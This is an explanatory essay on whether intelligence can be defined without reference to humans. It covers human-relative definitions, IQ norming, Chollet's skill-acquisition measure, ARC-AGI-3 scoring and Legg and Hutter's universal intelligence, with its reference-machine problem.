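# Can Intelligence Be Defined Without Reference to Humans, and Is Human Intelligence a Dead End?

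## The argument and its two opposite conclusions

Intelligence is the everyday word for whatever lets a person learn, reason, plan and solve problems. People also use it of animals and, since the middle of the twentieth century, of machines. Psychologists can say how intelligent one person is compared with other people, but there is no agreed way to say how intelligent people are as a species. This matters in the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), where writers speak of "human-level" systems and of "superintelligence", an intellect far above ours. Both terms place humans on a scale with room above them. Some critics doubt that such a scale exists, while others think that it does and that humans may be rather low on it. Both camps can start from the same observation, that we seem able to say what intelligence is only by referring to ourselves.

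*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) is a set of questions and answers for lay readers by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field. One question is whether there is a "solid definition of intelligence" that doesn't depend on a comparison with human intelligence. McCarthy answered "Not yet," because researchers understand only some of the mechanisms of intelligence and can't yet say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent.

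This is puzzling because McCarthy had defined intelligence without mentioning people in his previous answer. He called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Presumably he did not consider this definition solid. It leaves open which goals count and in what surroundings, and how to separate the computational part of a success from strength, luck or good tools. An *independent definition* of intelligence is one that somebody could both state and apply without mentioning humans. McCarthy had met the first condition, but seems to have thought that nobody could meet the second yet. In practice, he used people as the comparison. Wherever people beat computers at a task, or a computer needs a great deal of computation to match them, he concluded that the programmers do not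 understand the mechanisms the task requires.

A *human-relative definition*, by contrast, mentions humans, human tasks or human scores. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes him as defining a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Applying this definition requires no theory of what intelligence is, only a comparison with human results, so it can't be applied if the reference to humans is removed.

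Another approach is *definition by example*, which fixes what a word means by pointing to a case of it, as in "intelligence is what we have". The risk is misunderstanding, as when a parent points at a tomato to teach the word "red" and the child thinks it means "round". *General intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar confusion. We know of only one organism whose thinking applies so much more widely than a chimpanzee's, so people sometimes identify that breadth with humanity, and then with our overall level of ability. But breadth and level may not go together in a mind of a very different design, and pointing at a human does not show which of the two we meant.

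In October 2016, at a conference in Zagreb, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the difficulty as an objection to Bostrom. The text of his talk, posted on his website Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), calls this first objection "The Argument From Wooly Definitions". Cegłowski says that "general intelligence" can mean, depending on the context, human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language or a knack for correct predictions. He particularly distrusts the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart entity could emulate a less intelligent one however differently the two are built. "With no way to define intelligence (except just pointing to ourselves)", he writes, we do not even know whether it is a quantity that can be maximised, and human-level intelligence might be a trade-off.

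The first complaint, that writers slide from one meaning of "intelligence" to another, is the easier of the two to meet, because a writer can choose one meaning and keep to it. Matthew Graves, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the better arguments were vague but not equivocal. The second complaint remains even when the word is used consistently, because a writer who always uses "intelligence" to mean "what we have" still cannot say how much of it is possible.

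Neither man was alone in this worry. In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers, most of them in AI, questions about AI and its risks. He posted their replies on LessWrong, where *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the people who answered. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, noted there that Kruel's interviewees had several times raised doubts about the concept of intelligence, including whether it is well defined only for things much like humans. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, for example, the computer scientist Peter Bentley called intelligence "extremely hard to define, even harder to measure" and human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, avoided the problem by estimating instead when AI could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. He guessed there was an even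 chance of this by 2050. His test is relative to humans and makes no claim about intelligence as such. Kruel's interviews were informal and included only people who chose to reply, so they show that the doubt comes readily to experts but give very little evidence of how many share it.

### The argument in steps

Neither McCarthy nor Cegłowski sets the reasoning out formally. Put into steps, it goes something like this:

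1. We have no independent definition of intelligence. The best we can do is point to ourselves.
2. Without an independent definition, humans are the standard of intelligence, and nobody can rate a standard by comparing it with itself.
3. So we do not know whether humans are good at intelligence, or whether anything could be better at it.

People hold the first premise in weaker and stronger forms. McCarthy's "not yet" describes the current state of a science. People identified gold by pointing to samples long before chemists could say what gold is, and chemists could then test whether those samples were pure. If intelligence is like gold, we can start by pointing to ourselves and later use a theory to judge how good an example we are. Cegłowski's "no way" sounds more final, though he does not argue that the situation must last. The strongest form is in the title of an *Aeon* essay, *Why intelligence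 exists only in the eye of the beholder*. If that is right, there is nothing for a theory to discover, and the first premise will always hold.

The lack of an independent definition is also easy to overstate. The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that, viewed narrowly, there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked for one, a line that *The Futility of Intelligence*, another forum post, repeats from a paper by Shane Legg. Several of these definitions might make no reference to humans, and the experts might just disagree about which to use. If so, the first premise should be that we have no *agreed* independent definition. That weakens the rest of the argument, because humans could do well by some of the definitions and badly by others, and we could find out which.

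The second premise is true of standards in general, but it does not support all of step 3. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the length of the metre. It made no sense to ask whether that bar was a good length for a metre, but a plank could still be longer than the bar, and anyone could check this by laying the two side by side. Similarly, if humans were the standard for intelligence, we could not grade humans, but something else could still exceed them. The second half of step 3 follows only if we add that, unlike with length, we do not know what "longer" would mean for intelligence. The argument therefore needs Cegłowski's doubt about quantity as well as the lack of a definition.

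We can also grade humans on some tasks without using humans as the standard. The *optimum* on a task is the best possible performance, which we may know by proof, calculation or exhaustive search. In noughts and crosses, exhaustive search shows that neither side can force a win, so a player who never loses and takes every available win has reached the optimum. We can establish this without defining intelligence, but it gives us a grade only for noughts and crosses. Whether many such grades would add up to a grade for intelligence depends on whether intelligence is anything more than doing well at tasks, and answering that again requires a definition.

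### Two readings of the same ignorance

Suppose we grant step 3 anyway. Sceptics about superintelligence conclude that "smarter than a human" is either meaningless or unsupported. Bentley comes close to the first view. He told Kruel that all life on Earth has human-level intelligence "in one sense", since every species has been evolving for the same length of time and solves the problems of its own niche very effectively. On that view, species cannot be ranked by intelligence at all. Cegłowski takes the second view, that there might be something to be smarter *at*, but those who predict a superintelligence have not shown that there is. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, are more moderate. They reject linear models of intelligence but still compare AI with humans in particular domains, calling it superhuman in some and subhuman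 in others.

Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that if we have only ever measured intelligence against ourselves, we may have overrated our own. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the concept is "really designed to designate human-level intelligence", and human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example: "Chess. We suck." People lack the memory to search through possible sequences of moves as a machine does. In remarks that appear in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun added that we seem general to ourselves because we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many that we cannot imagine.

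Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give the academic version of the argument. They describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities and see no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point for progress. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they also hold that the human brain, even under ideal conditions, covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. It is unclear what follows from this, since most possible problems may be of no interest to anyone, and a machine with finite memory might cover an infinitesimal fraction as well. And the goal they propose in place of human-level AI still refers to humans, because it is a system able to learn to exceed them at anything important that they can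 do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Nobody in this exchange seems to dispute that machines beat people at chess, or that people invented both chess and the machines. They disagree about how much each fact should count towards intelligence, which an agreed definition would settle.

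Something similar happened when Kruel stopped asking when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive. He now asked how hard it would be, once an AI was roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, to build one that was substantially better. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, replied, "It isn't hard to do better than humans." He said the earliest expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists, already outperformed most people. Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, agreed that machines could come to have more computing power and knowledge than humans and solve problems better, but he saw no evidence that they could be "substantially better" in the principles that define intelligence. They could both be right, since Cohen was talking about performance on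 tasks and Wang about the principles behind that performance.

Step 3 alone favours neither side. Someone who has seen only one tree cannot say whether it is tall or short. Similarly, if we do not know whether humans are good at intelligence, we cannot conclude that they are bad at it or that nothing could do better. A sceptic may fairly ask for evidence before believing in superintelligence, but would also need evidence to be confident that it will never arrive.

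One tempting argument starts from our ignorance of how smart a mind can be. Cegłowski, setting out the case he means to attack, says that intelligence probably has some natural limit, but that there is "no a priori reason" to think we are anywhere near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times. If humans could be anywhere below the limit, it would seem a strange coincidence for them to be right at the top.

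The chance that the limit is close to our level depends on how one assigns probabilities. Let *r* be the number of times by which the limit exceeds us. If every value of *r* from 1 to 60,000 is equally likely, the chance that the limit is less than twice our level is about 1 in 60,000. But if we let *s* be our share of the limit, so that *s* = 1/*r*, and assume that every value of *s* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of the same outcome is one half. Not knowing the limit gives us no reason to prefer either assumption. Both also presuppose that "twice as smart" means something, which someone who accepts the first premise is hardly entitled to assume. Cegłowski himself calls the distance to the limit an empirical question that we don't know how to answer.

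So each camp needs further support for its conclusion. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that intelligence is not a single number, but points out that humans still far surpass chimpanzees and suggests that machines could surpass us in the same way. Whether or not this argument from a known case is a good one, it no longer depends on our not knowing how to define intelligence.

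### Three senses of "dead end"

A related claim is that human intelligence is a dead end. "Dead end" can mean at least three things, with quite different consequences for *built systems*, systems whose abilities come from design or training rather than from natural selection acting on genes.

A dead end can mean a *limit*, where little further improvement is possible. A perfect player of noughts and crosses has reached a limit, because even a more intelligent opponent can't beat him. If human intelligence as a whole were like that, the sceptics would be right about superintelligence, and for a much better reason than the lack of a definition.

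A dead end can mean a *local optimum*, where better designs exist but small steps cannot reach them. Cegłowski's talk gives the example of a cheetah. Someone who met one before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle does, but evolution had no direct path to one and had to produce humans first, who then built it. If human intelligence is this sort of dead end, evolution may be stuck while engineers are not, which is roughly what people who think we are easily surpassed want to show.

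A dead end can also mean *self-destruction*, where the trait ends the species that has it. A species clever enough to build nuclear weapons might kill itself off with them. That would have no bearing on whether better minds are possible, since a species could destroy itself well below the limit of intelligence or right at it. The claims also need different evidence. The first motorcycle to outrun a cheetah proved that the cheetah was not at the limit of speed, but not that cheetahs could have evolved to run faster or that their speed would drive them extinct.

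## Definitions that take humans as the standard

People who needed a definition of intelligence have often ended up defining it relative to humans, which is the best evidence for the first premise, that we have no independent definition. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". We can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence. Playing chess takes intelligence in a person, so writing a chess program counts as AI.

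The philosopher William Rapaport (2020), in an article also called *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that we can remove the reference to humans simply by deleting "if done by men". This leaves the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence. But to apply that definition we'd have to know which things require intelligence no matter who or what does them, a question the deleted words let us skip. Rapaport also cites the 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave AI its name, in which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. He calls this free of anthropomorphism. That seems right, but here too the reader has to know what intelligence is.

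The deletion might even change which tasks count. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would also have let them learn many other things. A program can play well because its programmers did the thinking, or because it trained on an enormous number of games. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. If he is right, people need intelligence to play chess well, but a program can do it without intelligence.

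Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, does not define intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that was better than people at something would have to hide it. Turing expected fast and accurate arithmetic to give the machine away, and suggested that it could make deliberate mistakes. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. His only reply was that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. Chollet regards the game as a device in a philosophical argument, and objects that people who use it as a real test leave judges to define intelligence when the judges have no clear definition either.

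### What an IQ score leaves out

An IQ score looks more like a measurement, but it compares people with other people. Testers take a person's raw score, subtract the average for the population (usually people of the same age) and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. They then put the result on a scale with its middle at 100:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − population mean) / standard deviation

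Suppose the mean on an IQ test is 40 correct answers and the standard deviation is 8. Someone with 52 correct answers is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 122.5. Now suppose that everyone can answer twice as many questions, that the test is long enough to register this, and that the testers work out new norms. The same person gets 104 correct answers, the mean is 80, and the standard deviation is 16, so the person's IQ is still 122.5. Everyone else's IQ also stays the same, and the average is still 100. A population has the same average IQ on a test normed to it whether its members are geniuses or dunces, so the average doesn't measure how good people are at thinking.

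Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. Raw scores on IQ tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but test publishers kept resetting the average to 100. Researchers detected the rise only by comparing results with older norms.

Raw scores therefore hold information that IQ discards, but they still depend on humans in other ways. Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, because other tasks would be pointless, and that psychologists validate the tests against things people value, such as success at school. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that "intelligence is what the tests test". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) takes up his worry that testers set aside most of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence and keep only what a test can measure. This is a fair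 complaint against anyone who treats IQ as a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for someone who only wants to predict which pupils will do well.

### Whether the human reference could be removed

These definitions could all refer to humans out of habit or convenience. Psychologists study people, and Minsky needed a one-sentence definition for a preface. Showing that the first premise will always hold requires an argument that the concept of intelligence itself depends on humans.

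The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue in their *Aeon* essay *What is intelligent life?* that intelligence depends on the observer. They think "intelligence" is a label people give to a mix of independent traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, communication and skill with tools. Spotting these traits in others helped our ancestors decide whom to copy, befriend, marry or watch out for. The traits look like a single thing to us because they occur together almost only in modern humans. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real, but only for someone who stands at the right angle to the sun and has eyes that divide up the spectrum as ours do.

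On this account, we call something intelligent when its solution to a problem surprises us. California ground squirrels seem clever to us when they chew up old rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but stupid when they freeze in front of cars, although keeping still normally protects them from predators that detect movement. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the prey. Discovering this changed what people expected of the spiders, but not the spiders themselves. Conversely, a chess program's play stops seeming intelligent once we can predict that the program will win.

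If Chollet is right, people stopped calling chess programs intelligent because they had been mistaken about chess. They had assumed that playing well takes a general ability to learn, as it does in humans, and discovered that it doesn't. In that case, the change brought their use of the word closer to what they had meant all along, and had little to do with surprise. We might also go on crediting *Portia* with planning long after it has stopped surprising us.

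Even if Desmond and Haslam are right about why we have the word, that doesn't settle what it refers to. We presumably evolved to like sweetness, for example, because it led our ancestors to sugar. Chemists can measure the sugar in a drink without tasting it, but they could not define "sweet" without mentioning tasters, because aspartame also tastes sweet and what it shares with sugar is mainly its effect on our tongues. To rule out a definition independent of humans, Desmond and Haslam would have to show that intelligence is like sweetness rather than sugar content, meaning that no description in terms of goals, learning or information covers roughly the cases we call intelligent. They do show that the traits arose at different times in our history, and that we cannot infer from a sea otter's use of tools that it can count. This is some evidence for their view, but traits with separate histories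 can still serve a common function.

Even if intelligence were a matter of human judgment, something could still be more intelligent than humans, just as a plank can be longer than the metal bar that once defined the metre. But it would be more intelligent only by human standards.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "cruel", for example, both describes it as causing suffering and condemns it. Likewise, to call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what is worth doing well. They find such decisions throughout the definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as broadly capable as a person. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which assumes that other work matters less. Apple co-founder Steve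 Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee, whereas the *Levels of AGI* framework leaves out physical tasks. A brilliant program with no body would do well by *Levels of AGI* but fail Wozniak's test, and we could not determine by measurement which standard to prefer.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are probably right that no definition of intelligence is neutral. But a definition can express human values without mentioning humans. A vet's idea of a healthy horse reflects what people want for horses, and she can apply it by taking the horse's temperature and watching it walk. Similarly, someone who admires quick learning could define intelligence as quick learning and measure it with only a clock and some things to learn. The thick-concept argument would rule out a definition independent of humans only if the description could not be separated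 from the approval, so that nobody could even pick out intelligent behaviour without understanding why people admire it, and if the values involved were peculiar to humans. Some philosophers believe the first of these about thick concepts in general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't try to establish either, and don't need to, because their aim is for people to make the choices behind a definition openly and democratically. They regard disagreement about those choices as legitimate.

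### Chollet's formula and its human frame

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Someone testing a system still has to choose the tasks, and Chollet uses humans as the standard for that choice.

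His formula gives each task a score and averages the scores over the range. Leaving out some detail, the score for a task is

value × skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

- *Skill* is the level of performance that the task demands, and *value* is how much we care about reaching that level on that task.
- *P* stands for priors, what the system has before it starts. Take the shortest computer program that solves the task. *P* is the share of that program which the system's starting state already supplies.
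- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a proportion of the length of the same program. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and meets it again, it counts again.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if we have both the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

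Suppose two systems, each starting with priors of 0.2, reach the required skill on a task where value and skill are both 1 and *GD* is 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The second needs experience of 1.0 and scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A system that had the whole solution built in would have a *GD* of zero and so would score zero, however well it performed. The full formula also allows for luck in training by weighting each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

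The formula doesn't mention humans, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the values, and Chollet argues that a human frame of reference is "necessary" for that choice. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. One method can be better than another only for some range of problems, so a measure of intelligence has to specify that range. Possible problems do not all arise equally often in our universe, but Chollet, like LeCun, thinks human intelligence is too specialised to handle even all those that do arise. He compares the mind to the body. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and throwing, and bodies that evolved on the savanna can climb Everest, but they would die almost anywhere in the universe. Similarly, people can learn linear algebra but can hardly do spatial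 puzzles in four dimensions.

If human intelligence is specialised too, there is no universal range of tasks on which to base a test. The choice of range is then subjective, and Chollet says that "at this time" the tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess. He therefore rejects the universal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed, which does not refer to humans.

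I find the first half of this argument more convincing than the second. A measure does need a range of tasks, or at least a way of weighting them. But "at this time" makes the human range a practical necessity, closer to McCarthy's "not yet" than to a proof that nothing else is possible. The argument is also about which tasks to set, not what counts as doing them well. People chose chess because they enjoy it, but that doesn't make the best human player the best possible player. Chollet himself sees no a priori reason to think human efficiency is an upper bound, and he says that systems with greater efficiency or a broader range than ours would exceed human intelligence. So someone can accept his human frame of reference and still reject the conclusion that we cannot know whether anything could be better than us.

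### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which turned these ideas into a series of tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so humans set both the range of tasks and the standard of performance. The test consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. To keep out anything learned at school, the designers use only ideas that people are thought to have from birth, such as objects, simple geometry and agents with goals.

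Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed, returning the rest to their developers. This rule would have excluded any game that machines could learn but people could not. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true partly because of how the games were selected, as with the questions on an IQ test, and it does not mean that any one person solved them all.

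The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each level of a game, the Foundation sets the human baseline at the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. It divides this baseline by the machine's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1%. The maximum score for a level is 115%. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%, as does the official scorer, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games. Later levels carry more weight, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

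The Foundation introduced the cap on levels so that a freak shortcut on one of them could not distort the result. But the two caps together limit the total score to 100%, so a machine that matches the human baseline on every level scores the same as one that needs half or a tenth as many actions. On a single level, a machine reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further improvement does not raise its score. A machine can also score 100% without matching people on every level. In a game with five levels, it can take nearly 20% more actions than people on the last level if it reaches the cap on the first four.

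The ceiling hardly mattered for a few months, because the best system at the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That test used the standard version of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of preserving the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, but it is less obvious which result is the fairer comparison with people, who can also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

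*ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report from December (Faisal, 2026), gives a score of 100% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the provider's harness. That score could be only a tenth of a percentage point higher than its predecessor's, however much better the model was at these games. The winner of a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

The raw action counts are more informative. In a run that scored 98.6% with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This doesn't make it twice as intelligent as a person, because the baseline is a median from at most ten people whom the Foundation did not select for puzzle skill, and the best human players may do much better. The comparison also leaves out time, computation and money. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize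 paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. People were therefore about 25 times cheaper and would rank ahead of Astra on cost. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is messier.

A human-relative scale can extend above human performance. For another set of games, called AI GameStore, *VISTA* divides the machine's points by the human median and sets that median at 100. The formula has no cap, so a machine with three times the median number of points would score 300. But the games themselves limit how high scores can go. For example, it may be impossible to finish a level in fewer than eight actions, or to get more than a thousand points. Comparing machines with people doesn't show where that limit is, or how close people already are to it.

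## Definitions that do not mention humans

If we could define intelligence without mentioning people, we could ask how well people do by that definition and whether anything could do better. In the best-known attempt, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to McCarthy's definition, which didn't specify which goals or environments count. Legg and Hutter tried to specify both mathematically.

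### Universal intelligence

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a number between 0 and 1, called the *reward*, and then the agent picks an action. Animal trainers use rewards similarly. They can't explain a task to a rat, but they can give it food when it does the right thing and let it work out what that is.

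In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total can never exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its expected total is 0.5, while an agent that always guesses two heads is right a quarter of the time, so its expected total is 0.25. Legg and Hutter call this expected total reward *V*, and every agent has a *V* for every environment. If the coins were biased, an agent that noticed and changed its guess would get a higher *V* than one that didn't.

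Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. After 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, 10 is a more reasonable guess than 58, even though there is a polynomial that fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. With this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average.

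They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, or *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has an enormous *K*, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the record itself. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), so every extra bit halves the weight. One can think of the weight as the chance of writing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

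Putting these together, the universal intelligence of an agent is

the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Nothing in this formula refers to people or to human tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess, which is just one environment and not an especially simple one. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would rank. They pointed out that much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

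AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can work out *K* in every case, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter's definition does not depend on humans, but anyone applying it has to use an approximation.

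### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a single instruction for something that takes a page in another. Legg and Hutter's *K* is the length of the shortest program for a particular universal computer, the *reference machine*, which they have to choose.

The choice of universal computer can greatly change an environment's weight. A universal computer can run any program written for another one if it also has a translator, and the same translator works for every program. Changing the computer therefore changes *K* by at most the length of a translator, however complex the environment. But the weight halves with each extra bit of *K*, so a translator of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024 in either direction.

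Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents, A and B. (Real programs would be longer than the ones in this table.)

| Environment | *K* | Weight | *V* for A | *V* for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256. B's score is 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028 = 0.253. A is slightly ahead even though B does better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has more weight than the other two together. If the reference machine is changed to one on which the second environment has a *K* of 2 and the first a *K* of 3, their weights swap. A's score then falls to 0.169 and B's rises to 0.291, even though neither agent behaves differently.

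Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. They constructed an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then chose weights that give this environment, for example, 99.9% of the total and divide the rest among all the others. Under those weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

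The same sort of trick can give a bad agent a high score. For any agent that a computer could simulate, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as one acts exactly as that agent would, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. If this environment has enough weight, the agent scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter note that this holds even for an agent that does nothing, and conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

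That seems a little strong, because nobody would choose these weights except to prove a theorem, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to find out by imagining universal machines that keep turning into one another, with changes more likely when they need a shorter translator. If this process settled down to give each machine a definite share, the machines with large shares could count as natural, but it doesn't settle down. We could instead require the reference machine to need only a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we'd have to choose the standard machine.

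One result holds whichever reference machine we choose. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent that a computer could simulate gets the highest possible score, but that some such agents come as close to it as we like. They can do this by looking up AIXI's first moves in a long enough table. If a computer could in principle simulate a person, that person scores below the maximum, and some other computable agent scores higher. So by this definition, something could be more intelligent than any human, although it might be a different agent for each reference machine. But the table might be too big to fit in the universe, so the result gives us no reason to think that anyone could build such an agent.

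### No free lunch

Counting all environments equally would avoid the choice of weights, but differences between agents would then cancel out over all possible problems, according to the No Free Lunch theorem that Chollet cites. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. In the example above, equal weights would put B ahead, with an average of 0.733 against 0.433 for A, but the example has only three environments, and there are presumably others in which A does better.

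A small case shows why. Suppose an agent sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with 00, and one of these continues with 0 and the other with 1. The same is true of the sequences that start with 01, 10 or 11. An agent that always expects the second bit to repeat is therefore right in four of the eight cases. So is one that always expects a change, and so is any other agent, because as many sequences break a pattern as continue it. Longer sequences contain more patterns, but noticing them still doesn't help if every sequence counts equally.

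Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't weight all environments equally. They are right, and they couldn't have weighted infinitely many environments equally anyway. But the theorem still suggests why their agents' scores differ. A clever agent scores higher than a stupid one only because the weights favour environments where its kind of cleverness helps.

We also can't do without weights altogether. Without them, we might call one agent more intelligent than another only if it *dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. B doesn't dominate A in the example, because A does better in the first environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes everything else, so even AIXI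 doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing.

### Whether the weights bring humans back in

A definition of this kind needs weights, and somebody has to choose them. Chollet argues for using the human range of tasks because there is no universal one. The alternative is to get the weights from the world that every agent has to live in.

This view has considerable merit, because the world is far more regular than a random choice from all possible sequences. Objects mostly stay where they are, things affect their neighbours more than they affect distant things, and what has happened many times before tends to happen again. Bacteria, octopuses and robots have to cope with these facts as much as we do. A definition that gives more weight to regular environments therefore favours agents suited to our universe rather than humans in particular.

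However, the two reference machines in the example could both give more weight to regular environments and still rank two very regular environments differently by simplicity. If we choose between the machines by picking the programming language that seems most natural, we are probably relying on our own habits. Physics might help in principle, since some regularities are more common than others, but nobody has worked out weights from it.

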